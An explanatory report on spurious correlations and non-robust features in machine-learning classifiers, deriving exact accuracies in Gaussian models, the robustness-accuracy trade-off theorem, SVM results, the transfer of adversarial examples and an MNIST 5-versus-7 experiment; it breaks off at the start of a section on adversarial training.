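# Spurious correlations, non-robust features and the Gaussian models used to study them

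## What makes a feature spurious, and what makes it non-robust?

Spurious correlations and non-robust features are two reasons why a machine-learning system can score well on test data and then fail in use. A spurious correlation links the right answer to something that does not determine it, such as the grass in the background of most cow photographs. A non-robust feature also predicts the right answer, but a tiny, deliberate change to the input can reverse what it indicates. Researchers mostly study the two problems separately, as Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) observed in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. Some of the confusion about how the problems relate is about terminology. Much of the theory uses artificial data from bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions whose centre depends on the right answer, because a classifier's accuracy on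 such data often has an exact formula.

### Classifiers, training and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns a label y. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a greyscale photograph, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With two classes, the labels can be written as +1 and -1. Examples come from a data distribution, which determines how often each pair (x, y) occurs. The developer fits the classifier to examples from the training distribution. Most of the theory deals with linear classifiers, which multiply each input number by a weight, add up the results and predict the sign of the total, sign(w·x). A neural network first computes intermediate quantities from the input, and its last layer then combines them in much the same way.

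Fitting a classifier means choosing its parameters θ (for a linear classifier, the weights w) so as to make a loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the classifier's output for x gets further from the correct label y. Standard training minimises the average loss on unperturbed examples:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Here E is the average over the distribution. In practice the developer averages over a finite training set. Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test examples that the classifier gets right.

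A deep network with high standard accuracy can still misclassify an image after a hardly perceptible change. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by adding a small perturbation to images, which they found by maximising the network's prediction error. The same perturbation could also make a second network, trained on different images, misclassify the input, so the effect was not an accident of one training run. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with an example in which a network labels a picture of a panda correctly but gives a different label to a copy that people can't tell apart from the original.

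Two measures of the size of a perturbation δ come up often. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixel values, and shifting every one by 4/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.016 but an ℓ2 norm of about 0.5. An adversary with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 could instead change only one pixel, moving it halfway from black to white. The limit is called the perturbation budget, ε. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 is common for images, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) uses it for medical scans.

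A budget that small can do great damage because small changes to many inputs add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this for a linear classifier with n inputs and weights of average size m. If the adversary moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total w·x changes by εmn, which grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε. The paper tested a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Under an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is clearly visible, but people still read the digits without trouble.

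Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that the classifier still gets right under the worst allowed perturbation. To raise it, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the model against it. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by projected gradient descent. The algorithm repeatedly takes small steps that raise the loss, moving the input back into the allowed set whenever it leaves. The developer then updates θ on the perturbed examples. For a handful of images, they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points each. The final losses clustered tightly, which is evidence,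 though not proof, that attacks of this type could not raise the loss much further.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Standard training rewards only predictive power. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) based their definitions on this observation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that maps an input to a single number. It might measure how furry the animal in a picture is, or compute a weighted sum of pixels that means nothing to a person. They rescale every feature to have mean zero and variance one, so that multiplying a feature by ten does not make it look ten times as predictive.

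A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

Since y is either +1 or -1, the product y·f(x) is positive whenever the sign of the feature agrees with the label. A feature that correlates negatively becomes useful once one flips its sign. A useful feature is robust, or "robustly useful", if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation of every input:

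E[ min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful but non-robust feature has a ρ clearly above zero but does not satisfy the second inequality for any γ ≥ 0, so the adversary can push its average agreement with the label below zero.

Suppose a feature's values are scattered with variance 1 around +0.1 when the label is +1, and around -0.1 when the label is -1. The average of y·f(x), the label times the feature, is 0.1, so the feature is slightly useful. An adversary who can move the feature by up to 0.2 can subtract 0.2 from every positive example and add 0.2 to every negative one. This swaps the two centres and lowers the average to 0.1 - 0.2 = -0.1, so a classifier that relied on this feature would be wrong more often than right. A feature that equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise has an average of 0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9, which the same attack lowers only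 to 0.7. Both features come from the shifted-Gaussian model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which combines one reliable feature with many weak ones. In that model's notation, the mean shift η is 0.1, the reliability p is 0.95 and the attack budget ε is 2η.

Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the perturbation budget. With ε = 0.05, the weak feature would keep an average agreement of 0.05 and count as robust. Robustness also depends on the kind of change allowed, which need not be defined by a norm. Tsipras and colleagues mention rotations and translations of an image as alternatives, and think the right choice depends on the domain.

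The definitions hold y fixed while x moves, which makes sense only if the budget is too small to change what the input really shows. In *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020) describe the extreme case for two Gaussian classes, where an adversary can shift a point by the full distance between the class centres. The adversary can then make either class look like the other, and no classifier does better than guessing. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adding a useful, robust feature to a useless, easily manipulated one can produce a sum that formally qualifies as useful and non-robust, even though its informative part is robust. They reply that if all useful, non-robust features were such sums, networks could not have generalised as they did in their image experiments. Even so, according to *Optimism in the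 Face of Adversity* (2020), the literature had continued to use the two terms loosely for whatever makes standard and robust classifiers separate the data differently.

### Three meanings of "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation between two variables is spurious if neither causes the other and the link comes from chance or a third variable. Machine-learning researchers rarely use this definition. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12. In 126 papers, a correlation was called spurious because it does not generalise, in 104 because it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 because it does harm, and in 53 because a person would not use it. Some papers gave several of these reasons. We need to separate three meanings before we can ask how spurious and non-robust features relate.

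A chance correlation exists only in one finite sample. Bell and Wang give the example of the moon's phase and air quality, which happen to move together in a small sample but not in a new one. Over n training examples, a feature unrelated to the label still has a sample correlation with it of around 1/√n. With 100 examples that is 0.1, and about 45 of 1,000 unrelated features will by chance have a correlation of at least 0.2, positive or negative. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists this sampling noise as a source of spurious correlations, along with biased data selection and classes in which one kind of example dominates.

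Biased selection produces a correlation that is real in the training distribution but fails in another setting. Photographers find cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier can learn the background and then mistake a cow on sand for a camel. More photographs of the same sort don't help, because they contain the same correlation. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes two standard test cases. CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, contains very few blond men, so a model trained to recognise blond hair learns to use gender. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides, the training images come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth, so a model that has learned the first three hospitals' staining patterns can be misled. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalises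 the idea by dividing the input into core features, whose distribution given the label is the same in training and test data, and spurious features, whose distribution given the label changes.

Average accuracy can hide this kind of failure. Let ζ be the share of training examples in which a spurious attribute agrees with the label. If ζ is 0.95, a classifier that used only the attribute would reach 95% standard accuracy on data like its training data, but it would misclassify every example in which the attribute and label disagree, including all blond men. Researchers therefore also report group accuracy, which is the accuracy on examples with the same label and attribute, and focus on the group where it is lowest.

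Some correlations hold everywhere, yet people would not accept them as a reason for the label. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. The moon drives both and neither affects the other, but a model that predicted tides from brightness might do reasonably well. Imperceptible patterns in images can also be of this type. Ilyas and colleagues note that, to a classifier, "a tail" or "ears" is no more natural than any other equally predictive pattern. Yet *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024), in discussing adversarial examples, applies the word "spurious" to features that are highly predictive but incomprehensible to humans. That use of the word depends on how the feature looks to people, which does not determine whether the correlation would break in a new setting.

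A larger sample gets rid of chance correlations, and data from other settings can expose correlations that fail there, but neither helps with a stable correlation that people merely find odd. Ilyas and colleagues meant their non-robust features to be predictive on fresh test data from the same source, which rules out pure chance but not failure in other settings.

"Spurious" is even harder to define for features of language. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different, and the probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. A director's name in a film review has a low probability of both, and a model should ignore it. The word "not" has a low probability of sufficiency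 but often a high probability of necessity, because a reader who misses it can't tell whether one sentence contradicts another. Researchers had called both features spurious, partly with good reason, because the crowdworkers who wrote contradictions for one kind of dataset tended to negate the original sentence. As a result, "not" predicted "contradiction" more strongly in the data than it should. So a feature can be part of the true reason for a label and still have an inflated correlation with it.

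From here on, a core feature determines the label and stays linked to it when the data distribution changes. A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Moayeri and colleagues express spuriousness as conditional independence, meaning that once the core features are known, the spurious ones carry no further information about the label. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) offers a more practical test for images: whether the feature is part of the object, as fur is part of an otter. Under either definition, a spurious correlation may or may not hold in another dataset.

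### Two distinctions, four kinds of feature

A feature is core or spurious depending on its relation to the label, and robust or non-robust depending on how much a small change to a single input can shift its value. Neither property determines the other, and image classification has plausible examples of all four combinations.

| | Robust | Non-robust |
|---|---|---|
| Core | The overall shape of a dog | Small details of the animal, such as a cat's whiskers, where a faint change can disguise them |
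| Spurious | Grass or sand in the background | A faint pixel pattern that the collection of the data left in one class |

Image backgrounds separate the two ideas most clearly, because a background can be spurious without being non-robust. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, trained networks on images from nine classes with the objects removed, so that only backgrounds remained. The networks still classified about 40 to 50% of ordinary test images correctly, against 11% for guessing. When objects were pasted onto other backgrounds, 87.5% of them had at least one background that made a network predict the background's class. Backgrounds are therefore useful for prediction, but it is dangerous to depend on them. Replacing a background, however, is a huge perturbation by the standards of adversarial examples. If the feature is the average brightness along the image's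 border, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 can shift it by at most 0.016, which is negligible if pastures and deserts differ by several tenths.

A particular network may detect grass in a roundabout way that an adversary can exploit. The table entry describes what the image makes possible, but the definitions apply to the function that a classifier actually computes. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguish the two by calling the thing in the image a pattern and the network's response to it a feature.

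Springer and colleagues also asked whether non-robust features respond only to artefacts of the dataset that have nothing to do with the object, or also to small pieces of the object itself, such as a dog's nose, that don't look meaningful alone. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images altered so that only non-robust features matched the labels, then tested it on images rebuilt so that only robust features were informative. If non-robust features responded only to artefacts, the network should have scored about 10%, the rate for guessing. It scored between 21 and 23% on most versions of the test. In a stricter control, where the robust features in the training images pointed to a wrong class, it scored 11 to 14% on those versions. Springer and colleagues treat that figure as a lower bound. It is only slightly above guessing on CIFAR-10, but on a second dataset with nine classes the control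 reached 22 to 25%, about twice the rate for guessing. At least some non-robust features therefore come from the object rather than from artefacts of the dataset.

Moayeri and colleagues found several earlier papers claiming that adversarial vulnerability originates in spurious correlations. It can when the spurious feature is faint, but core features can be faint too, and a small perturbation does little to alter a spurious feature as conspicuous as a meadow. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the backgrounds they studied may be a different sort of spurious feature from the ones those papers referred to. Spurious and non-robust features do overlap in practice. When Mouton and colleagues trained networks on non-robust features alone and then tested them on medical images with blur, noise or altered contrast, accuracy on four of five datasets fell to little better than chance, even though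 these changes were not adversarial.

### The accuracy of a linear classifier on Gaussian data

With Gaussian data, we can list every feature and calculate exactly how informative each one is, which nobody can do with photographs. The normal, or Gaussian, distribution N(m, s²) is the bell curve with mean m and variance s². The standard normal distribution function Φ(z) gives the probability that a draw from N(0, 1) falls below z. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84, Φ(2) is about 0.98, and Φ(-z) = 1 - Φ(z). If the weak feature from the earlier example is Gaussian, its sign alone gives the right label with probability Φ(0.1), or 54%. After the attack, this probability falls to Φ(-0.1), or 46%.

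The standard model for several features together is the two-class Gaussian mixture, in which x follows N(yμ, Σ). One class is centred at μ and the other at -μ. Both classes share the covariance matrix Σ, which has the variance of each feature on its diagonal and the covariances between features elsewhere.

A linear classifier is right when y(w·x) is positive. A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian features is itself Gaussian, a fact that *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) uses for the same purpose, so y(w·x) follows a normal distribution with mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw. The probability that such a variable exceeds zero is Φ of its mean divided by its standard deviation. Hence, as Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi state it:

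standard accuracy = Φ( w·μ / √(wᵀΣw) )

The numerator measures how far apart the weighted sum puts the classes, and the denominator measures how much the sum varies within a class. Doubling every weight doubles both, so only the proportions among the weights matter. The frequency of each class doesn't affect overall accuracy, because the classifier is equally accurate on both classes. In the same lemma, the formula for robust accuracy subtracts ε times a norm of w from the numerator.

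If two uncorrelated features have variance 1 and mean shifts of 1 and 0.5, a classifier that uses only the stronger feature, w = (1, 0), has an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84.1%. Equal weights give Φ(1.5/√2), or 85.6%. Weights in proportion to the mean shifts, w = (1, 0.5), give 86.8%, the highest accuracy any weights can achieve. In general, when both classes are equally common, the best weights are Σ⁻¹μ, the solution of Fisher's linear discriminant analysis. As *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) notes, this linear rule is the Bayes-optimal classifier, meaning that no classifier of any form has higher standard accuracy, even with full knowledge of the distribution. If the features are uncorrelated, it gives some weight to every feature whose mean shifts with the label, however slightly.

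## Why does standard training rely on many weak features?

A few weak features make little difference to the Bayes-optimal classifier, but thousands of them together can outweigh a feature that is far more reliable than any one of them. The classifier then depends on information that a small perturbation can reverse.

### The shifted-Gaussian model

The model has one strong feature, x₁, and d weak features, x₂ to x_{d+1}. Each example arises as follows:

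- The label y is +1 or -1, each with probability 1/2.
- The strong feature x₁ equals y with probability p and -y otherwise.
- Each weak feature is an independent draw from N(ηy, 1), so its mean is η in one class and -η in the other.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) set p = 0.7 in *There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness*, the first version of *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They called the choice fairly arbitrary because any value strictly between 0.5 and 1 gives qualitatively similar results. The later version leaves p free. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) use p = 0.9. The examples below use p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03.

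A classifier that predicts the sign of x₁ is right 95% of the time. Its robust accuracy is also 95% for any ℓ∞ budget below 1, because x₁ is always +1 or -1 and a smaller change can't flip its sign. The sign of a single weak feature is hardly better than chance, giving the right label with probability Φ(0.03), or 51.2%.

### What averaging does to weak features

The average of the d weak features has the same mean as each of them, ηy, but its variance is only 1/d. Its standard deviation is therefore 1/√d, and the probability that it has the right sign is

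standard accuracy of the average = Φ( η√d )

In the example η√d is 3, so the accuracy is Φ(3), or 99.87%. Each feature contributes 0.03 on average in the direction of the label, which adds up to 300 over 10,000 features. The random parts partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only 100. The signal grows in proportion to d and the noise in proportion to √d, so with enough weak features the signal far exceeds the noise. With 100 features the average is right 61.8% of the time, with 1,000 it is right 82.9% of the time, and with about 3,000 it matches the strong feature.

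Equal weighting is the best way to combine these features. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) shows that when features have equal variances and no correlations, the best weights are proportional to the mean shifts, which are all equal here. A majority vote among the signs of the weak features would be slightly less accurate, at about 99.2%, because it discards how far each feature lies from zero.

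Tsipras and colleagues describe the average as a single "meta-feature" that correlates highly with the label. Its accuracy depends only on the product η√d, so the features can be arbitrarily weak if there are enough of them. With a million features, η = 0.003 gives the same 99.87% accuracy, although each feature alone is right only 50.1% of the time.

### How a small shift reverses the average

An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can subtract εy from every weak feature. The average then moves by ε towards the wrong class while its standard deviation stays the same:

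robust accuracy of the average = Φ( (η - ε)√d )

| Perturbation budget ε | (η - ε)√d | Robust accuracy of the average | Robust accuracy of x₁ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99.87% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 97.72% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 1 | 84.13% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 0 | 50.00% | 95% |
| 0.04 | -1 | 15.87% | 95% |
| 0.06 | -3 | 0.13% | 95% |

The average's accuracy falls to 95% when (0.03 - ε) × 100 = 1.645, at ε ≈ 0.0136. For larger ε, the strong feature alone is the better classifier. At ε = η the average carries no information, and at ε = 2η its accuracy equals its error rate at ε = 0.

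Averaging doesn't protect against the adversary because it cancels only independent noise. The adversary's 10,000 shifts all point the same way, so they add up just as the signal does. If each feature instead moved by 0.06 in a random direction, most of the shifts would cancel and the average's accuracy would barely change, at 99.86%.

A budget of 0.06 is small compared with the natural variation of the data, at 6% of a weak feature's standard deviation within a class. Changing all 10,000 weak features by 0.06 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.06 × √10,000 = 6, while two random examples of the same class lie about 141 apart. However, the centres of the two classes are also exactly 6 apart in the weak features, so the attack covers the full distance between them. The much larger random variation within each class makes it hard to notice how short this distance is.

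### The best weighting of strong and weak features

Ignoring x₁ wastes information. The Bayes-optimal classifier uses all d + 1 features to pick the more probable label. Both labels are equally common, so this is the label under which the observed features are more likely.

For the strong feature, the ratio of the two probabilities is p/(1-p) if x₁ = +1 and (1-p)/p if x₁ = -1. The logarithm of this ratio is x₁ ln(p/(1-p)). For a weak feature with value x, the ratio of the two Gaussian densities is

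exp(-(x - η)²/2) / exp(-(x + η)²/2) = exp(2ηx)

and its logarithm is 2ηx. The features are independent once the label is known, so the logarithms add:

ln[ P(y = +1 | x) / P(y = -1 | x) ] = x₁ ln(p/(1-p)) + 2η(x₂ + … + x_{d+1})

The Bayes-optimal classifier predicts the sign of this total, which is the log-odds of the label being +1. It is linear even though x₁ isn't Gaussian. In the example, x₁ has weight ln(19), or about 2.94, which is about 49 times the weight of each weak feature, 0.06. But there are 10,000 weak features, and their combined contribution has mean 18y and standard deviation 6. The strong feature can change the prediction only if that contribution lies within 2.94 of zero, which happens in about 0.6% of examples.

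When x₁ is right, it adds 2.94 to the evidence for the true label, and when it is wrong it subtracts 2.94. The standard accuracy is therefore

0.95 × Φ( (18 + 2.94)/6 ) + 0.05 × Φ( (18 - 2.94)/6 ) ≈ 99.95%

Including the strong feature reduces the error rate from 0.13% to 0.05%. It does very little for robustness. If the adversary shifts every weak feature by 2η and leaves x₁ alone, the weak contribution has mean -18y, and the accuracy becomes

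0.95 × Φ( (-18 + 2.94)/6 ) + 0.05 × Φ( (-18 - 2.94)/6 ) ≈ 0.6%

Logistic regression arrives at the same weights when it has unlimited data and no penalty on the weights. It fits the log-odds as a weighted sum of the features, which is their exact form in this Gaussian model, so minimising its average loss gives the Bayes-optimal classifier. Heavy reliance on weak features is therefore the correct solution to the standard training problem, and a better optimiser or a larger sample would only bring the classifier closer to it.

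### The trade-off theorem

A different classifier might combine the features more cleverly and keep both kinds of accuracy high. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none can. In the report's notation, their theorem is:

A classifier with an error rate of at most α on unperturbed examples has a robust accuracy of at most α·p/(1-p) against an ℓ∞ adversary with ε ≥ 2η.

For p = 0.95, the factor p/(1-p) is 19. A classifier with 1% error therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 0.1% error has at most 1.9%. As the error rate approaches zero, so does the robust accuracy.

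The proof needs only one attack, which subtracts 2ηy from each weak feature and leaves x₁ unchanged. A budget of 2η allows this, and robust accuracy can't be higher than accuracy under any single allowed attack. The attack changes each weak feature's distribution from N(ηy, 1) to N(-ηy, 1), so the weak features of an attacked example have the same distribution as those of an unattacked example from the other class.

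Let t be the class whose distribution the weak features follow. On unperturbed examples t is the true label, and on attacked examples it is the opposite of the true label. The strong feature may agree or conflict with t:

| | Unperturbed examples | Attacked examples |
|---|---|---|
| True label | t | -t |
| Share in which x₁ agrees with t | p | 1-p |
| Share in which x₁ conflicts with t | 1-p | p |

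Once t and x₁ are known, the inputs have the same distribution whether or not an adversary has altered them. The classifier therefore has to treat both cases alike. Let u be the probability that it predicts -t when x₁ agrees with t, and v the probability that it predicts -t when they conflict. Predicting -t is a mistake on an unperturbed example and correct on an attacked one, so

error rate on unperturbed examples = p·u + (1-p)·v

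accuracy on attacked examples = (1-p)·u + p·v

Multiplying the error rate by p/(1-p) gives p²/(1-p)·u + p·v. The v term equals the one in the accuracy on attacked examples. The u term is at least (1-p)·u, the corresponding term in that accuracy, because p is at least 1/2 and so p² ≥ (1-p)². The accuracy on attacked examples is therefore at most p/(1-p) times the error rate, which proves the theorem.

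The strong feature x₁ and the weak features sometimes indicate different labels. In ordinary data, this usually means that x₁ is wrong, so an accurate classifier follows the weak features. Under attack, such conflicts are common and usually mean that the adversary has altered the weak features. Following x₁ would then usually be right, but it would reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs where the features conflict.

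The argument applies to any classifier, because u and v are defined for a deep network or a lookup table as well as for a linear rule. The proof also doesn't involve a training set, so the bound holds even for someone who knows the distribution exactly. Raghunathan and Xie (2019) explain the conflict by noting that the allowed perturbations can change the output of the Bayes-optimal predictor, so no predictor can be optimal in both respects.

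The theorem needs p to be below 1. If x₁ were always right, ordinary data would contain no conflicts, and a classifier could reach 100% standard and robust accuracy by following x₁. The bound also becomes weak as p approaches 1. With p = 0.999, the factor is 999, so a classifier with an error rate of 0.1% could still have a robust accuracy as high as 99.9%.

The bound is exact at α = 1-p, where the classifier that uses only x₁ has u = 0 and v = 1, giving an error rate of 1-p and a robust accuracy of p. The bound can still be close at smaller error rates. In the example, a classifier that follows x₁ on a random 20% of inputs and the average of the weak features on the rest has an error rate of 1.11%. Its robust accuracy at ε = 0.06 is 19.1%, against a bound of 21.1%. The Bayes-optimal classifier falls proportionally further below its bound, with a robust accuracy of 0.6% against a bound of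 1.0%. This is because over two-fifths of its errors occur where x₁ and the weak features' class agree, and those errors add almost nothing to its robust accuracy.

Gaussian distributions make the accuracies easy to calculate, but the proof requires only that the adversary can exchange the two class distributions of the weak features. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) restates the model with unspecified distributions for the two classes. In this version, if p is above 1/2, any classifier that is more accurate than x₁ on ordinary data is less accurate than x₁ under the exchange.

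One can object that such an adversary has changed what the input shows. After the attack, the log-odds in the example favour the wrong label by about 15 on average, so even an ideal observer unaware of the attack would usually get it wrong. Liu separates "relevant" perturbations, which change the true class, from "irrelevant" ones, which don't. The shifted-Gaussian model assumes that the label stays the same, which is reasonable for a photograph in which people still see a dog. But if people can recognise the dog almost without error after the attack, the image must contain robust information with p close to 1, and then the theorem allows both high standard accuracy and high robust accuracy. So proving the trade-off in this model doesn't show that real data force it.

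### A proof for support vector machines

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that training a soft-margin support vector machine (SVM), a standard method, produces a non-robust classifier. A soft-margin SVM is a linear classifier trained to minimize the loss max(0, 1 - y(w·x)) plus a penalty on large weights. This loss is zero only if the total w·x has the right sign and is at least 1 in size. They chose the SVM for mathematical convenience and expected the proof to adapt to other methods, such as logistic regression.

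For η ≥ 4/√d and p up to 0.975, the SVM with weights of total length 1 that minimises the loss over the whole distribution has a standard accuracy above 99%. Its robust accuracy at ε ≥ 2η is below 1%. With d = 10,000, the condition requires η to be at least 0.04, slightly more than in the example above. (Training the same SVM on perturbed examples leads it to drop the weak features.)

The proof first combines the weak features into one quantity, z = (x₂ + … + x_{d+1})/√d. This is possible because the weak features are interchangeable, so the best solution weights them equally. If η = 4/√d, z follows N(4y, 1). The classifier predicts the sign of w₁x₁ + vz, where v is now the weight on z and w₁² + v² = 1.

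If v were below 1/√2, the strong feature x₁ would have the larger weight. This feature is wrong in a fraction 1-p of examples, and z often doesn't offset the error, so the average loss would be more than 0.016 × (1-p). Putting all the weight on z gives an average loss below 0.0004, which is smaller whenever p is at most 0.975. For these values of p, the minimum must therefore have v ≥ 1/√2.

With that weighting, the weak features produce the correct prediction in at least 99% of ordinary examples, whatever the sign of x₁. Shifting each weak feature by 2η towards the wrong class changes the mean of z from 4y to -4y, and the weak features then produce the wrong prediction just as often.

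*Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (2022) proved a similar result in the same kind of model. The SVM has a standard accuracy above 99%, but its robust accuracy is below 0.2% when the budget is at least twice the mean shift. The weak features also dominate its predictions. Both theorems concern the best classifier for the whole distribution, so the low robust accuracy can't be due to a shortage of data.

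### Why adversarial examples transfer

Szegedy and colleagues found that a perturbation computed for one network can also fool another network trained on different images. The shifted-Gaussian model provides a possible explanation. An attacker can subtract 2ηy from each weak feature by knowing the label and the data, without knowing anything about the classifier. Every classifier that gets its high accuracy from the weak features has to use them in much the same direction, so the same altered input misleads all of them. Tsipras and colleagues suggested that this might explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues made the same argument for non-robust features in general, provided the two classifiers use the features in a similar way.

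In this model, adversarial examples transfer better between classifiers with larger training sets. Suppose two developers each collect n examples and set the weight of each weak feature to the sample average of y·xᵢ. Each weight then equals η plus noise with a standard deviation of 1/√n. An attacker who knows only the first classifier moves each feature by 0.06 against the sign of its weight in that classifier. If n is 10,000, almost all the signs are correct, and the second classifier's accuracy falls from 99.8% to 0.2%. If n is 1,000, about 17% of the signs are wrong. The second classifier's accuracy then falls from 98% to about 26%, while the first classifier's falls to 0.2%.

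Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved a more general result for linear classifiers. When several linear classifiers are trained on independent samples from the same distribution, with high probability some directions fool many of them on many inputs at once. They extended the result to large classes of two-layer networks. Adversarial directions transfer from these networks to linear classifiers, but not necessarily the other way round.

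An attack that uses only the data has also worked outside the Gaussian model. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) shifted inputs along the difference between the two class means. In the shifted-Gaussian model, this moves every weak feature by the same amount. The paper derived conditions on the data under which such shifts transfer, and showed that they can fool quadratic models as well as linear ones.

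Tramèr and colleagues also measured how many weaknesses two networks share on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For two fully connected networks and perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 5, they found on average 44 mutually perpendicular directions that fooled the first network. About 25 of them also fooled the second. These counts are compatible with a linear model, in which one direction is the most effective but others can also work. They proved that, in a space with enough dimensions, up to 1/a² perpendicular directions can each have at least a fraction a of the greatest effect, so 25 directions can each have a fifth of it. For two convolutional networks, the usual type for images, they found about 15 directions, of which only 2 transferred.

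However, Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples failed to transfer between linear and quadratic models. Two classifiers can both be accurate and fragile while depending on different features. This can't happen in the shifted-Gaussian model, because every accurate classifier there relies on the same weak features.

More recent experiments fit the model less well. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared a large and varied set of image classifiers and found that adversarial examples from adversarially trained models transferred better than those from standard models. Transfer was strongest when both the source and the target were adversarially trained. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also reports stronger transfer among robust classifiers, and weak transfer when either model was standard. It found almost no similarity between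 the parts of the input to which two standard models were sensitive.

The model can explain transfer among robust classifiers, because they would all use x₁, and an attack large enough to alter x₁ would affect them all. It does not as easily explain why transfer is weak between standard models, where it should be clearest. One possible explanation is that real images contain far more weak features than any network uses, so separately trained networks end up using different ones. *Defense That Attacks* suggests a compatible explanation, that adversarial training moves networks towards more meaningful features, which different networks are more likely to share.

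### A test on handwritten 5s and 7s

To see whether standard training uses weak features in real data, Tsipras and colleagues trained two linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST, one in the standard way and one adversarially with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. Each of the 784 pixels is a feature, and the size of E[y·xᵢ] measures how strongly pixel i correlates with the label. They compared each pixel's weight in the two classifiers with this correlation.

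The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that were very weakly correlated with the label, including some in the background. Some of those correlations may exist only by chance in the training set. The adversarially trained classifier gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Tsipras and colleagues had expected this threshold to be roughly ε, because an adversary with budget ε can cancel any weaker correlation.

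The absolute values of the weights also added up to more in the standard classifier (41.1) than in the adversarially trained one (13.7). For a linear classifier, the adversary can change w·x by at most ε times this sum, which is 8.2 for the standard classifier and 2.7 for the adversarially trained one. Under attack, the standard classifier got 15.0% of test images right and the adversarially trained one got 74.7%.

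On unperturbed training images, the standard classifier had an accuracy of 98.4% and the adversarially trained classifier 94.1%. The test figures are unreliable. The later version of the paper gives the adversarially trained classifier a standard test accuracy of 70.05% and a robust test accuracy of 74.65%, which is impossible because the adversary can always leave an image unchanged. The first version gives a standard test accuracy of 70.05% for the standard classifier and 92.10% for the adversarially trained one, and the later version swaps them. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how much adversarial training reduces standard accuracy, though it is still good evidence about which pixels each classifier uses.

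Tsipras and colleagues also controlled which features were available by ranking the pixels by their correlation with the label and using standard training on only the highest-ranked ones. Beyond a certain number of pixels, adding weaker ones raised standard accuracy and lowered robustness. The model predicts this trade-off, although MNIST doesn't satisfy its assumptions because neighbouring pixels are far from independent. With only a few strongly correlated pixels, standard training produced a linear classifier that was more robust than the adversarially trained one.

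## What does adversarial training do with the weak features?

Standard training gives some weight to every feature whose mean shifts with the label. Adversarial training of a linear classifier under an ℓ∞ budget gives weight to a weak feature only if its mean shift is larger than the budget. This follows from the formula for the worst attack.

### The cost of each weight

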